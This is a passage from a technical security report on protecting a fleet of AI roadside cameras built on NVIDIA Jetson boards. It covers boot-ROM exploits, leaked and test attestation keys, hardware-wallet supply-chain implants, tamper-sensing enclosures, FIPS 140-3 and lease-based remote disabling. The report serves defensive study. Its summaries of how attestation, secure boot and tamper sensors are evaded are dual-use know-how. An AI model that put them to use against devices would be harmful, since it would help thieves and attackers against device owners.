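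Katze began with a Magic Leap One, a headset that uses the Tegra X2 chip, after its maker had shut down the servers needed to activate it. A bug in the bootloader let Katze take control over USB, and a second bug preserved that control after a restart. A maker could fix both with a software update. Katze then disturbed the power to a development board during start-up to copy its boot ROM, and found a third bug in the ROM's USB recovery mode. This bug gives an attacker the highest level of control on every Tegra X2. Katze also demonstrated it on Tesla's Autopilot hardware, which uses the chip in versions 2 and 2.5.

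Finding the bug took fault injection and a long period of failed attempts, but using it mainly takes access to a USB connection.

Attestation is not reliable protection here, even with a discrete TPM, because an attacker who controls the first code to run can supply false measurements. Katze demonstrated control of the chip but not a forged quote. Even so, a verifier has no earlier code to rely on that is free of the attacker's control.

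The finding covers only the Tegra X2, so it doesn't show that the newer Orin or Thor processors have the same problem. If somebody found a similar flaw in the cameras' processor, the authority would have to replace the boards or keep people away from the USB connection.

### Leaked keys and test keys

An attacker who has a trusted key can pass attestation without exploiting a software flaw. Android phones are the largest example. A phone's TEE can hold an attestation key whose certificate leads back to Google, and banking and other apps use it to check that the phone is genuine. People have extracted some of these keys and shared them online, and owners of modified phones use the copies to pass the check.

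Attestation can't reveal by itself that a key has been copied, because the copy makes the same signatures as the original. Google responds by publishing a list of revoked keys, which a verifier must consult. To stop services from using keys to track individual owners, Android's rules required makers to share each key among many phones, and suggested 100,000 phones per key. Revoking one leaked key can therefore make up to 100,000 phones fail attestation, nearly all of them untampered. Newer phones can instead obtain short-lived certificates over the internet, so Google can stop renewing those of a compromised phone.

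If each roadside camera has its own attestation key, the authority can revoke one without affecting the other 9,999.

In 2024, the firmware security company Binarly disclosed PKfail, a failure in how manufacturers handled the keys behind secure boot. On a PC, the Platform Key determines who may change the list of accepted software signers. American Megatrends, a firmware supplier, included a test version of this key in its sample code, with the words "DO NOT TRUST" in the certificate. Manufacturers were supposed to replace it, but several shipped it in hundreds of models. The private half of one of these test keys then leaked. Anyone with that private key and administrator access to an affected computer could add themselves to the list, and secure boot would accept malware they had signed.

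A TPM would have correctly recorded the test key in PCR 7, which covers the secure boot policy. But the computers shipped with the key, so a customer who recorded reference values from a new machine would have approved it. Reading the event log would have helped more, since the log includes the certificate and its warning. If an attacker later added a signer, PCR 7 would change, and a verifier that checked it would detect the change. Manufacturers can repair PKfail by replacing the key in a firmware update, if they still issue updates for the model.

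Makers of Jetson-based devices could repeat the mistake by shipping them with certificates from the simulated certificate authority that NVIDIA supplies for testing. Before accepting a delivery, the road authority should check that the cameras' certificates chain to the production root.

If a thief copies the firmware-signing key for a fleet of cameras built on Jetson Thor boards, the maker can switch to another of each board's 16 keys and revoke the stolen one. Each camera must first receive software signed with the new key, or it won't start after the revocation. A camera that is offline keeps accepting the stolen key until the revocation reaches it. The maker can revoke only 15 of the keys, so it has no remedy on those boards if the last one leaks. If the maker keeps all 16 private keys in one hardware security module, a single insider may be able to misuse them all, so the spares give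 more protection if they are stored separately.

### Expired certificates and outdated reference values

Secure boot can also reject good software. Most PCs rely on certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011, which began to expire in June 2026. In *Changes and New Features* (2026) for its BlueField-2 network processor, NVIDIA announced that from February 2026 it would sign new firmware only under Microsoft's 2023 certificate. NVIDIA told customers to make sure their computers recognised this certificate before 27 June, or the processor's start-up drivers might fail to load.

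PC firmware generally ignores a certificate's expiry date when it checks a signature, so old software usually continues to start. The main danger is that an owner installs new firmware on the network processor before updating the host computer's list of trusted certificates. The computer then rejects a genuine driver because the signer's certificate is not on the list. Updating the list first can prevent this, but if the computer needs the rejected driver to reach the network, a technician may have to repair it on site.

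The road authority's servers, and any ordinary PCs in its roadside cabinets, probably depend on Microsoft's certificates. Its cameras need not, because a Jetson's maker sets up its own UEFI keys.

Adding the new certificate also changes PCR 7, because that register covers the list of trusted signers. An untampered computer would then fail attestation until the verifier had the new reference value.

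The same thing happens with ordinary software updates. Suppose the authority updates a fleet of 10,000 cameras at 500 a day, which takes 20 days. If it replaces the old reference value on the first day, the 9,500 cameras still waiting will fail attestation. If it waits until the last day, the first 500 will fail for almost three weeks. The verifier therefore has to accept both values until the update ends, which lets an attacker keep a camera on the old release, with its known flaws, and still pass. A faster update shortens this period but increases the number of cameras affected if the new release is faulty.

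NVIDIA's notice doesn't estimate how many machines would fail to load their drivers, and the Jetson vulnerability records don't count sound boards that failed attestation after an update. An operator can measure the rate by updating a small group first, but a small group gives only a rough answer. Suppose the authority updates 100 cameras chosen at random and none fails. If the true failure rate were 3%, the chance of this would be:

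0.97^100 ≈ 4.8%

If a trial of 100 cameras produces no failures, we can be reasonably confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%, which could still mean up to 300 failures in the full fleet of 10,000. A trial of 1,000 cameras with no failures would lower that upper limit to about 30 failures.

### Implants around genuine chips

In autumn 2026, the makers of two popular hardware wallets found that criminals had altered some of their products. A hardware wallet is a small device that keeps the keys to its owner's cryptocurrency in a secure element. During set-up it displays a recovery phrase, a list of words that can be used to rebuild the keys if the device breaks, so anyone else who sees the phrase can take the cryptocurrency.

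Ledger, one of the two makers, said on 13 October that it had confirmed an implant in wallets from CryptoBilis, an authorised reseller in Southeast Asia. The implant captured the 24-word phrase during set-up and sent it over the mobile network, but didn't change the secure element or the operating system, according to The Block's *Ledger confirms hardware implant in CryptoBilis reseller units as MediaMarkt suspends sales* (2026). The attackers had bought genuine wallets, added their own circuitry and put them back on sale.

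By 18 November Ledger was also investigating "a few tampered units" in Berlin and two in Dubai, according to The Block's *Ledger expands hardware hack investigation to Germany, UAE as new cases emerge* (2026). Ledger maintained that its secure chip and operating system had no flaw, and that no confirmed case involved a device from its own website. The analytics firm Bitquery estimated that thieves had taken about $102 million from 335 wallets in Southeast Asia, an average of roughly $300,000 per wallet. Ledger has not confirmed any total. If the estimate is roughly right, the thefts were large enough to explain why attackers would pay for custom circuit boards and mobile connections.

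Trezor, Ledger's main competitor, confirmed implants in three of its Safe 5 wallets, also from CryptoBilis. unwire.hk's *正品 Trezor 硬件錢包被做手腳 3 部 Safe 5 經授權商售出可偷恢復詞* (2026) describes the implant as a board between the main circuit board and the screen. It copied what the owner saw and typed, then sent the data to the attackers over the mobile network. If it had no signal, it stored the data and tried again later. This implant also left the firmware and secure element unchanged.

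Ledger's wallets come with a Genuine Check, a form of attestation in which the device proves that it contains an authentic chip with Ledger's software. Tom's Hardware's *After a $93 million crypto hardware-wallet supply chain attack, Ledger to review* reports that the altered wallets passed this check because the implant was outside the chip. The result was correct for the chip, but many owners would have taken it to mean that the whole device was genuine.

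A camera would have the same weakness. An implant between the image sensor and the Jetson could copy or replace the footage while every PCR kept its approved value. A platform certificate wouldn't reveal an added part that doesn't identify itself. The authority's record of which camera is on which pole wouldn't help if somebody altered the camera in a warehouse or repair shop before installation.

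Software could partly counter this hardware attack. Trezor released firmware 2.13.1 on 11 November and said that it stopped the implants found so far from capturing anything, without owners having to remove them. Trezor did not say whether the update would also defeat a redesigned implant, and no update can make a stolen phrase secret again. It therefore advised CryptoBilis customers to move their money to a wallet with a new phrase, and offered replacements to those who had bought since March, even without signs of tampering. For the same reason, the authority would have to replace every key that an implant in one of its cameras might have captured.

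Trezor also cut about 80% of its reseller network and tightened the rules on who may store and handle its products. These controls make tampering harder but depend on people following them, and CryptoBilis was an authorised reseller when it sold the altered wallets. *Trezor warns some of its wallets may hide a seed-stealing implant* (Markovic, 2026) reported that owners had no dependable way to inspect a device.

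### What vulnerability records leave out

Vulnerability records count disclosed flaws, so they don't measure how many devices were attacked. A rival board with no entries may be safer than the Jetson, or it may have attracted less attention.

The records include a field for known attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA marked exploitation of CVE-2024-0148 as "none" about an hour after the flaw became public, which shows only that CISA knew of no attacks at the time.

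Low forecasts of exploitation are also less reassuring for physical attacks than for attacks over a network. The EPSS scoring system estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and gives about 0.3% for CVE-2024-0148 and 0.01% for CVE-2026-24153. Such forecasts rely on reports of observed attacks, which are unlikely to include a thief unlocking a stolen camera.

The wallet cases also show how long physical tampering can remain unconfirmed. Slides by the hardware hacker Joe Grand show that a warning about an altered Ledger Nano X appeared on Reddit in August 2025 (Grand (2026), in *Reverse Engineering a Ledger Nano X Hardware Implant*). Ledger confirmed the CryptoBilis implants 14 months later. The same day, Trezor's chief commercial officer wrote that there was "not a single piece of evidence" of compromised Trezor devices. But Grand said he had found implants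 in two Trezor devices and had told the company in August (Zetter (2026), in *Trezor Wallets Also Compromised with Implants*).

Trezor's later figures aren't enough to calculate a tampering rate either. Clubic's *Des circuits espions découverts dans des portefeuilles crypto Trezor* reports that 48 customers contacted the company, which confirmed one implant in its laboratory and two from photographs. Those three are about 6% of the 48, but all 48 customers had bought from a suspect reseller and chosen to come forward, and Trezor was still examining other devices. Trezor had received no reports of losses, but it can't see its customers' balances.

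Investigators noticed the Ledger thefts because money left hundreds of wallets at once and the transfers were visible on public blockchains. An implant that copied footage from a roadside camera would leave no such public record.

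## Experiments on detecting and answering physical tampering

Attestation missed the wallet implants because they were outside the chip it checked. To detect added hardware or an incoming drill, a camera needs a sensor that covers the space around its chips. The camera must then respond before the intruder succeeds. Detection and response can each fail, and the sensor can also raise false alarms.

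| Sensor | How it works | What it misses | With the camera's power off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lid switch | The closed lid holds down a switch | A hole through any other wall | Needs a battery |
| Light sensor | Light enters when someone opens the case | Work done in the dark | Needs a battery |
| Voltage, temperature and clock sensors | Circuits compare the chip's operating conditions with a permitted range | An opened case or a probe that leaves those conditions unchanged | Need a battery |
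| Conductive mesh | Drilling breaks thin conductors in the wall and changes their resistance | Holes fine enough to pass between the conductors | Needs a battery |
| Capacitive PUF enclosure | Drilling changes the electrical pattern that produces the camera's key | Very fine holes, and damage that error correction repairs | Needs no battery, but damage shows only at the next start |
| Radio sensing | A foreign object changes how radio waves travel inside the case | Places the waves hardly reach, and possibly non-metal tools | Needs a battery |

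### Sensors on the chip

Voltage, temperature and clock sensors can detect attacks that disturb a chip's operation, such as the one that extracted the secrets of AMD's firmware TPM. In *NonSense*, Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) examined these sensors on FPGAs. When they sped up a chip's aging with heat and raised voltage, the sensors' normal readings drifted, mostly in the first hundred hours. A detection threshold set at the factory may therefore work poorly as the chip ages.

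The chip's built-in temperature sensor eventually returned a code for −273°C (absolute zero). The team saw no alarm, perhaps because the overheating alarm responds only to high readings. They recommend a separate check that each reading is valid. In another test, sensors in different parts of the same chip reacted differently to the same temperature, so a single heat correction would not suit all of them.

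The ageing test used one board under heavy stress, so it doesn't show how soon a camera's sensors would drift. But it gives the road authority a reason to ask how a supplier recalibrates them. Recalibration needs limits, or an attacker could gradually shift the accepted range.

### When the battery runs out

A mesh protects a device only while a circuit is measuring it. Maringer and Hiller (2025) point out in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* that this monitoring has to continue from the day the device leaves a trusted factory until the end of its life, even if the device is mostly switched off. The monitoring therefore has to cover shipping and storage, when criminals seem to have altered the wallets.

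A designer has to decide how the camera responds when its battery dies. If the camera ignores the loss of power, a thief can wait for the battery to run down and then open the case. If it treats the loss of power as tampering, it erases its keys, or loses them automatically because the same battery powered the memory that held them. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, insist on treating power loss as tampering, because nobody can know what happened to the monitoring circuit while it was off.

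The second option is safer but causes trouble in a large fleet. Cameras that spend too long in a warehouse would arrive without keys, and a long power cut could erase the keys of every camera on a road. Changing the battery usually means opening the case, so the design also needs an authorized way for technicians to open it, which an insider could misuse.

### Enclosures that produce their own key

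A PUF enclosure needs no battery because its key depends on the enclosure itself. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) describes a foil that wraps around a circuit board. The foil has two layers of 16 copper conductors, each 0.1 mm wide and 0.1 mm from the next. Wherever two conductors cross, they can store a small electric charge. The amount they can store, called the capacitance, varies slightly from one foil to another because no factory can make two exactly alike.

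The electronics inside the foil compare its capacitances in pairs, which gives 128 values. At start-up, the device turns these values into a key that decrypts its other keys. A 0.3 mm drill destroys at least two conductors and changes many of the values. The device then computes the wrong key, fails to decrypt the others, and raises an alarm. Someone who removes the foil while the power is off gets the encrypted data but not the key.

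Once the device is running, its keys are in memory and the foil's start-up check is over. Reading all 128 values takes about 50 milliseconds, and producing the key takes longer. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report on protecting data-centre AI chips, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that the whole procedure might take seconds, whereas active sensing can respond in roughly milliseconds. PUF designs therefore add a faster alarm that works while the device is on. This alarm can use the main power supply, because cutting the power also clears the decrypted keys from ordinary working memory.

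### Telling a hot day from a drill

Temperature changes the foil's capacitance, as drilling does. A camera has to recover the same key in winter and summer, but not after someone has drilled through the foil. Garb and colleagues treat meeting both requirements as the central design problem.

The study analyzed measurements from covers that use the same principle as the foil but protect only one side of a board. The measuring circuit expresses each of the 128 values as a number of points. An earlier design divides these points into 40 intervals, each 500 points wide, and uses the interval rather than the exact number. A value in the middle of its interval can therefore move by 250 points without changing the key.

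Warming a cover from 20°C to 60°C moved most values by up to 700 points, far enough to reach the neighbouring interval. The largest change was 1,500 points, which moved a value three intervals away. The device therefore needs an error-correcting code, which uses stored extra information to restore values that have moved.

But the error-correcting code repairs wrong values regardless of what changed them. Suppose it can repair 20 wrong values out of 128. If a hot afternoon changes 18 and a small drill hole on a mild morning changes 15, the camera will recover its key both times, even though the second change came from an attack.

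Heat shifts nearly all the values somewhat, while drilling severely disrupts the groups of values that involve the broken conductors. After the electronics subtracted each group's average, heating from 0°C to 60°C increased the standard deviation of the values by 207 points, compared with 787 for a drill hole. One earlier proposal uses this difference by correcting only values that move to a neighbouring interval and leaving larger jumps uncorrected.

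Garb and colleagues instead designed a wiretap code. It recovers the key despite the errors that noise and heat cause, but the additional errors from drilling leave an attacker with too little information to recover it. In simulations based on the measurements, a 306-bit secret gave 100 bits of security, meaning the attacker would still have to try about 2^100 possibilities.

Maringer and Hiller later calculated how large such an enclosure has to be. In one practical case, with each value stored as three bits, no code can reach 128 bits of security with fewer than 459 values. An enclosure with 1,400 values would be enough even if drilling destroyed 18% of them, or 36% under a different model of the attacker. The covers in the earlier study had only 128 values. The comparison is rough because the two papers divide the values differently and aim for different security levels, but it suggests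 that a small foil leaves little margin. Maringer and Hiller also proved that earlier schemes for storing the correction data could not reach the required level of security without leaking information about the key.

Reliability makes the design harder still. They give a target of no more than one failed key recovery in a million, or even in a billion. If each of the 10,000 cameras restarted once a day, the first target would allow:

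10,000 × 365 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 3.7 failures a year

The second would allow about one failure in 270 years. An authority could accept either rate, but the temperature measurements stop at 60°C, and a sealed box with a computer inside may get hotter than that in summer sun. Garb and colleagues cite a commercial HSM that tolerates up to 100°C before raising an alarm.

### Radio waves inside the case

Foils and meshes have to surround whatever they protect, whereas a radio sensor can cover a whole case with two antennas. Waves sent from one antenna bounce off the walls and components before they reach the other, so the signal that arrives depends on everything in the case.

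Staat and colleagues recorded the strength of this signal at many frequencies and used it as a reference. They compared each later measurement with it, frequency by frequency:

d = 1 − 2ab ÷ (a² + b²)

Here a is the reference strength and b is the new strength. The value of d is 0 if they are equal and 0.2 if the signal falls to half its reference strength, however strong the reference was. The detector averages d over all the frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

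A robot lowered metal needles through holes in the lid to imitate an attacker with a probe. The first tests used an empty aluminium box 60 cm long, with no fans or changes in temperature. The needle had little effect on the signal over the first 10 mm or so, but beyond that the signal changed more the deeper the needle went. The system reliably detected needles only 0.1 mm thick at a depth of 16 mm.

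The response is weak near the walls because radio waves are faint within about a quarter of a wavelength of a metal surface, or roughly one to four centimetres at these frequencies. If a camera's circuit board is fixed close to the back wall, an attacker who drills through that wall may reach it almost undetected.

The second target was a working server. Components blocked all but 170 of the 636 holes in its lid, and the team used the 117 of those in the area that the radio waves covered well. Before the test, the team took 300 readings of the untouched server and discarded the 30% of frequencies that varied most. Then, for ten days, the robot inserted needles 1 mm thick to a depth of 40 mm while the processors alternated between idling and full load.

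They then set the threshold just high enough that no reading of the untouched server exceeded it. With a laboratory instrument, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 positions, depending on when they looked. With a pair of radio chips that cost less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108 positions and missed it at 9 to 27. An authority that needed 10,000 systems might buy this cheaper version, and an attacker with an identical camera at home could look for the missed positions in advance.

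The needles were all metal, and the team acknowledges that a mostly plastic tool might leave a weaker trace. But the robot used existing holes, and drilling through a live case would probably disturb the signal more. Speed is also a limit, because each result averaged ten measurements, which took 0.25 seconds each with the laboratory instrument and 0.7 seconds each with the cheap chips. The team had not tried to make either system fast.

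### Less bandwidth and a programmable reflector

The original system used 7 GHz of radio spectrum, much of which regulators have assigned to other users. Staat joined a follow-up project that aimed to use less. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, inserted a 0.3 mm needle 20 mm deep at 250 positions in a desktop computer. They detected every insertion with 7 GHz of bandwidth but missed 193 (77.2%) with 20 MHz, about the width of one ordinary Wi-Fi channel. A needle changes the signal at only a few frequencies, which vary with its position, so a narrow band usually contains none of them.

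That result came from one fixed arrangement of reflections inside the case. The team had also installed a programmable reflector, a circuit board with 64 small elements, each of which can reflect a wave normally or inverted. Across 50 random settings of the reflector at the same frequency, the share of missed needles ranged from 36% to 70%.

A manufacturer can't attack every camera it makes to find the best setting, so the team used a computer search to find the one that made the received signal weakest. The signal is weakest when many reflections cancel each other out, and even a thin needle disturbs that cancellation. This setting's miss rate was near the bottom of the range for random settings. It was much lower than 77.2%, but still much higher than the rate with 7 GHz.

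The reflector also helps against an attacker who transmits a signal to hide the needle's effect. To calculate that signal, the attacker would need to know the reflector's setting, which the device can choose at random and keep secret. With 320 MHz of bandwidth, the device then missed fewer than 10% of the needles.

### Setting the alarm threshold

The readings from all these sensors vary even when nobody touches the device, so the designer must choose how large a change should count as tampering. A low threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues measured this trade-off by switching on a fan inside the computer.

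| Reflector setting | When they set the threshold | Fan during the test | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fan off | Off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | Fan off | On | 83% | 7% |
| Random | Fan on | On | 0% | 77% |
| Chosen to reduce the fan's effect | Fan off | On | 2.4% | 20% |
| Chosen to reduce the fan's effect | Fan on | On | 0% | 23% |

With a random setting, the fan made the detector nearly useless. Most readings of the untouched computer set off the alarm at the old threshold, and the detector missed three-quarters of the needles at a higher one. Choosing a setting while the fan was running solved most of the problem, because the signal then depended less on the space where the blades moved.

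Even a 2.4% false-alarm rate is too high for a fleet. If each of the 10,000 cameras took one reading an hour, the authority would get 5,760 false alarms a day.

The zeros in the table also call for caution because the team set each threshold at the highest reading from the untouched computer. None of those readings could exceed it, but later ones can. If 250 readings set the threshold and later ones vary in the same way, the chance that the next one will be higher than all 250 is 1 in 251. At one reading an hour, that would still mean about 960 false alarms a day across the fleet.

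Outdoor light causes a similar problem for software that checks whether someone has covered the lens. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) tested such software on 400 video sequences. The software raised false alarms in 21.7% of the sequences with rapid changes in brightness. Without a rule designed to ignore such changes, it raised them in 76.7%, and the switch between day and night also set off alarms. A roadside camera is exposed to headlights every night, so the authority would probably want to treat a covered lens as an attack only after it had stayed covered for some time.

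### What ten days without a false alarm can show

The server test ran for ten days with no false alarms at the chosen threshold. Suppose false alarms occur at random at a constant rate of r per device per day. The chance of seeing none in ten device-days is:

e^(−10r)

This falls to 5% when r is about 0.3. At 95% confidence, a clean ten-day test therefore rules out only rates above 0.3 false alarms per device per day. Across the fleet, that would be:

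0.3 × 10,000 = 3,000 false alarms a day

The figure of 3,000 is an upper bound, and the true rate could be zero. Ten days of data from one server are too few to distinguish zero from 0.3. The evidence is weaker still because the team chose the threshold after seeing the readings, which guaranteed no false alarms.

To show with the same confidence that the fleet would have no more than one false alarm a day, the authority would need 30,000 device-days without a false alarm. It could get them by watching 100 cameras for 300 days. Watching all 10,000 for three days would give the same total but much less assurance, since three mild days in May would reveal little about how the cameras behave in frost or a heatwave. The authority would also have to keep the threshold fixed throughout.

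None of the radio or PUF studies ran a test of this kind. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues leave long-term stability to future work.

### What FIPS 140-3 requires

Buyers usually rely on certificates instead of such tests. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the components that store keys and encrypt data. According to the Federal Register (2019), it takes its requirements from ISO/IEC 19790:2012 and ISO/IEC 24759:2017. Only the top two of FIPS 140-3's four levels require a device to detect and respond to physical tampering.

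AMD's *Physical Security* (2024) describes the requirements for level 3 and level 4 modules. A level 3 module must have a strong or hard enclosure that resists probing through its openings. It must also detect tampering at removable covers and doors and immediately erase all unprotected keys. Level 4 extends detection and response to the whole enclosure. Someone who drills through the solid wall of a level 3 module therefore has to get through hard material but might not trigger the tamper response.

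A level 3 module must also either have features that protect it at temperatures and voltages outside its normal range or pass tests in those conditions. A level 4 module must have the protective features, along with defences against deliberately induced faults. The testing laboratory atsec (2024) lists these requirements among the changes from the previous version, FIPS 140-2. Buyers should check which version a certificate refers to, because the last FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to "historical" status on 21 September 2026, according to Secure Controls Framework's *What is FIPS 140-3 and how does it replace FIPS 140-2?*.

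A certificate applies only to the module, so containing a level 3 module does not make a camera a level 3 device. AMD states that the company that builds the device is responsible for coatings and enclosures for AMD's chips. The physical requirements that AMD and atsec list also set no limit on false alarms, so a module might comply even if thunderstorms caused it to erase its keys.

Another gap is that the standard was not written with nation-state attackers explicitly in scope, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda. It reports estimates from leading firms that resistance to such attackers would take 18 months to four years to develop. Physical testing also still depends on a skilled person. NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream*, part of a project to automate validation, excludes physical tests, such as checking whether someone can peel off a security sticker without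 leaving a trace.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices rated level 4, the top level, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines. All four are security modules for servers, not AI cameras. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. The makers publish little about how their protection works, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the devices are strong or just little studied.

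### What the device does after an alarm

The response determines how much a false alarm costs.

| Response | What it achieves | How it can fail | After a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to a log | Helps an investigator later | The thief keeps the camera or deletes the log | Nothing to repair |
| Alert the operator | Lets the authority refuse to send the camera new keys | The thief cuts the power or blocks the mobile signal | Someone has to investigate |
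| Erase keys | Stops a thief from using the camera's identity or decrypting its stored model | The attack stops the erasure, or a decrypted copy remains in memory | Someone has to inspect the camera and load new keys |
| Blow fuses or destroy the chip | Stops any further use of the chip | The attack stops the response, or the thief already has the data | Someone has to replace the board |

Petrie and Aarne suggest reversing the alert, so that each device regularly sends an "all OK" signal and the operator investigates when one fails to arrive. Blocking the network then raises the alarm instead of suppressing it. On a mobile network, though, an ordinary loss of coverage would raise it too.

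Erasing keys is fast and leaves the hardware usable, but it protects the model only if the camera also clears the decrypted copy from its working memory. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes PUF enclosures in which the device deletes both the key and any decrypted data.

A chip can detect tampering and still fail to erase its secrets. Cetin and colleagues describe attacks in which a chip stopped working normally before it could clear them. An erasure circuit that needs the chip's clock, for example, can't work once the clock has stopped. They recommend circuits that can erase keys without the clock, and they argue that testers should time the whole process, from the first disturbance to the last erased bit. A supplier who reports only how quickly the sensor reacts leaves out how long the erasure takes.

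A more drastic response is to destroy the chip. O'Gara and colleagues mention blowing fuses or deleting calibration data that the chip needs to work. Petrie and Aarne describe antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently. A designer could scatter thousands or millions of them through a chip so that closing them disables it. The antifuses have to be part of the chip's original design, so a camera maker could not add them to a Jetson. It could more easily add a capacitor that sends a damaging voltage through the board. Both reports also discuss reactive materials that burn the chip's surface, which are better suited to a guarded data centre than to a camera on a pole above a pavement.

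Petrie and Aarne recommend destruction mainly for cases where the attacker wants to keep using the hardware, such as for AI work that an agreement forbids. The road authority is more concerned about its keys, model and footage, and erasing them is enough if it works. Destruction would also deter people who steal cameras to resell the Jetson boards, but every false alarm would destroy one of the authority's boards.

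Both responses also let an attacker disable cameras. Jamming the radio sensor designed by Staat and colleagues triggers the tamper response, so a vandal could disable a camera without opening its case. They argue that jamming gains an attacker nothing, which is true of a thief who wants the keys but not of a vandal. The metal case blocks some outside signals, and the team had no interference problems in a busy office building, but they did not test deliberate jamming.

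A camera could match its response to the strength of the evidence. It might only log a slightly unusual radio reading and send an alert, but erase its keys if a mesh breaks or two sensors agree. However, a careful attacker may stay below the higher threshold for erasing keys. The choice of response also depends on how likely an alarm is to be real, given how rare tampering is.

### Heat, vibration, repair and cost

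Enclosures that resist drilling also tend to trap heat. Petrie and Aarne suggest cooling data-centre chips that give off up to 1,200 watts by letting air through a metal foam that blocks any straight path for a probe. A Jetson gives off much less heat, but one in a roadside camera may have no fan and stand in the sun all day. Wrapping its board in a foil makes cooling harder, and higher temperatures increase the drift that the foil's error correction has to repair.

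The effect of vibration is largely unexplored. Staat and colleagues list vibration, humidity and mechanical shock among the real-world conditions that their test did not include. A cable that shifts inside the case changes the radio signal in much the same way as an intruder's tool does. If a device is mounted on a pole beside a busy road, passing lorries could move a loose cable every few minutes.

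The radio method also assumes a closed metal case. The robot's holes were 2.5 mm wide, far smaller than the 3 to 14 cm wavelengths, so very little of the signal escaped through them. A camera needs a window for its lens, and waves could pass through one several centimetres wide. Rain on the glass or a bird in front of it might then affect the reading. None of these studies tested a case with a window.

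Devices with a lid switch or a radio sensor are the easiest to repair, because a technician can close the case after authorised work and record a new reference. A mesh usually can't be opened and resealed, so a fault in a cheap component may mean scrapping everything inside. The PUF design from Garb and colleagues lets the owner set up a new key with the same foil, for example after transport. Any procedure for accepting a new reference needs strong protection, because an insider could install an implant and then record the altered camera as normal.

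The studies give few prices. The two radio chips would add less than $10 to each camera, or under $100,000 for the fleet, not counting antennas, a battery, installation and calibration. Staat and colleagues describe IBM's mesh-protected modules as expensive, with many delicate manufacturing steps and intensive quality control.

The authority could save money by enclosing only the parts that hold secrets. A small enclosure around a TPM or secure element would protect the camera's identity key, but not the model, which the Jetson decrypts into its own memory. Enclosing the Jetson as well would protect the model. Part of the cable from the image sensor would still be outside, where an attacker could attach an implant.

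## Designs for disabling a device remotely

A tamper sensor may not go off if a thief unplugs camera 4,217 and carries it away in one piece, or if an attacker takes over a camera through the network while it is still on its pole with its case closed. In both cases the authority has to act from a distance, and its options range from ignoring the camera to destroying it.

| Action | What happens | How the authority can undo it | If the camera is offline |
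|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse its data | The authority's servers ignore its alerts | Accept the data again | Works, because the servers do everything |
| Revoke its credentials | Servers that check the revocation list reject its certificate | Issue a new certificate | Works, but the camera keeps running |
| Withhold the model key | The camera can't decrypt its model at the next start | Send the key | Works after a restart, unless the camera holds its own copy of the key |
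| Lock it | The camera starts but refuses to work | Send an unlock command | Needs a lease that lapses on the camera |
| Return it to a recovery image | A known copy of the software replaces the current one | Reinstall the earlier software; local data may be lost | Needs a timer and a stored image on the camera |
| Erase it | The camera deletes its keys, model and footage | Load new keys and a new model; unsaved footage is gone | Needs a trigger on the camera |
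| Destroy it | The chip stops working for good | Replace the board | Needs a trigger on the camera |

The authority refuses data, revokes credentials and withholds keys on its own servers, so an attacker who controls the camera can't prevent any of this. But the camera keeps running, so a thief can go on using a model that is already in memory, and a hijacked camera can still be used to attack websites. Stopping the camera requires a component that still carries out the authority's commands when the rest of the device does not.

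If the camera uses the same certificate to send alerts and to fetch commands, revoking it first also stops the camera from receiving later commands to lock or repair it. The authority should therefore give each camera a separate credential for management.

Destruction is the hardest remote command to justify, because anyone who stole the command key could ruin the whole fleet. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes data-centre AI chips that keep their tamper response separate from the processor that receives outside instructions, so that nobody can wipe a chip's secrets or blow its fuses remotely.

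### Pushed commands and leases

A camera can be disabled by a pushed command or by a lease, which stops the camera when messages no longer arrive. A pushed command can take effect within seconds, but a thief can block it by removing the antenna. Office computers have the same limit. Microsoft notes in its list of remote actions for Intune, its device-management service, that a device must be connected to the internet to receive them.

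A lease can disable a stolen camera even where no signal reaches it, such as in a metal box in a cellar. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues that leases are the only reliable approach for chips in unknown places, since an "off" signal may never reach them. However, a lease will also disable a camera that can't renew it because a mobile mast is broken. An operator can use commands for the cameras it can reach and leases for the rest.

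Suppose each camera renews its lease once a day, and each renewal lets it run for seven days. A stolen camera that is kept offline can then run for another six to seven days, depending on how recently it last renewed.

The same limits apply to sound cameras when the network fails. All 10,000 keep working for the first six days. If their renewals were spread evenly over the day, they then stop at a steady rate:

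10,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 417 cameras an hour

After seven days the whole fleet is off. Changing the length of the lease moves both limits together:

| Lease | Renewal | Longest run after the last renewal | Outage that every sound camera survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Every hour | 24 hours | 23 hours |
| 7 days | Every day | 7 days | 6 days |
| 90 days | Every week | 90 days | 83 days |

The seven days start at the last renewal, which may come well after the theft. If a thief leaves the camera connected and the authority takes ten days to notice, the server will keep renewing the lease during that time, and the camera could run for 17 days after the theft. Remote attestation wouldn't shorten this if the thief didn't change the software.

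Petrie and colleagues suggest that a data-centre chip should stop working unless its owner installs a firmware update at set intervals, for example every three months. The interval would be adjustable, so the authority could issue longer leases before a planned network shutdown. Adjusting the interval helps less in an emergency, because a camera that already holds a 90-day lease won't receive a shorter one until it next makes contact.

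For an unplanned outage, Petrie recommends backup routes such as a satellite link or a hand-carried storage device. A technician who can visit ten cameras a day could rescue a few important ones this way, but not a whole fleet.

### The clock problem

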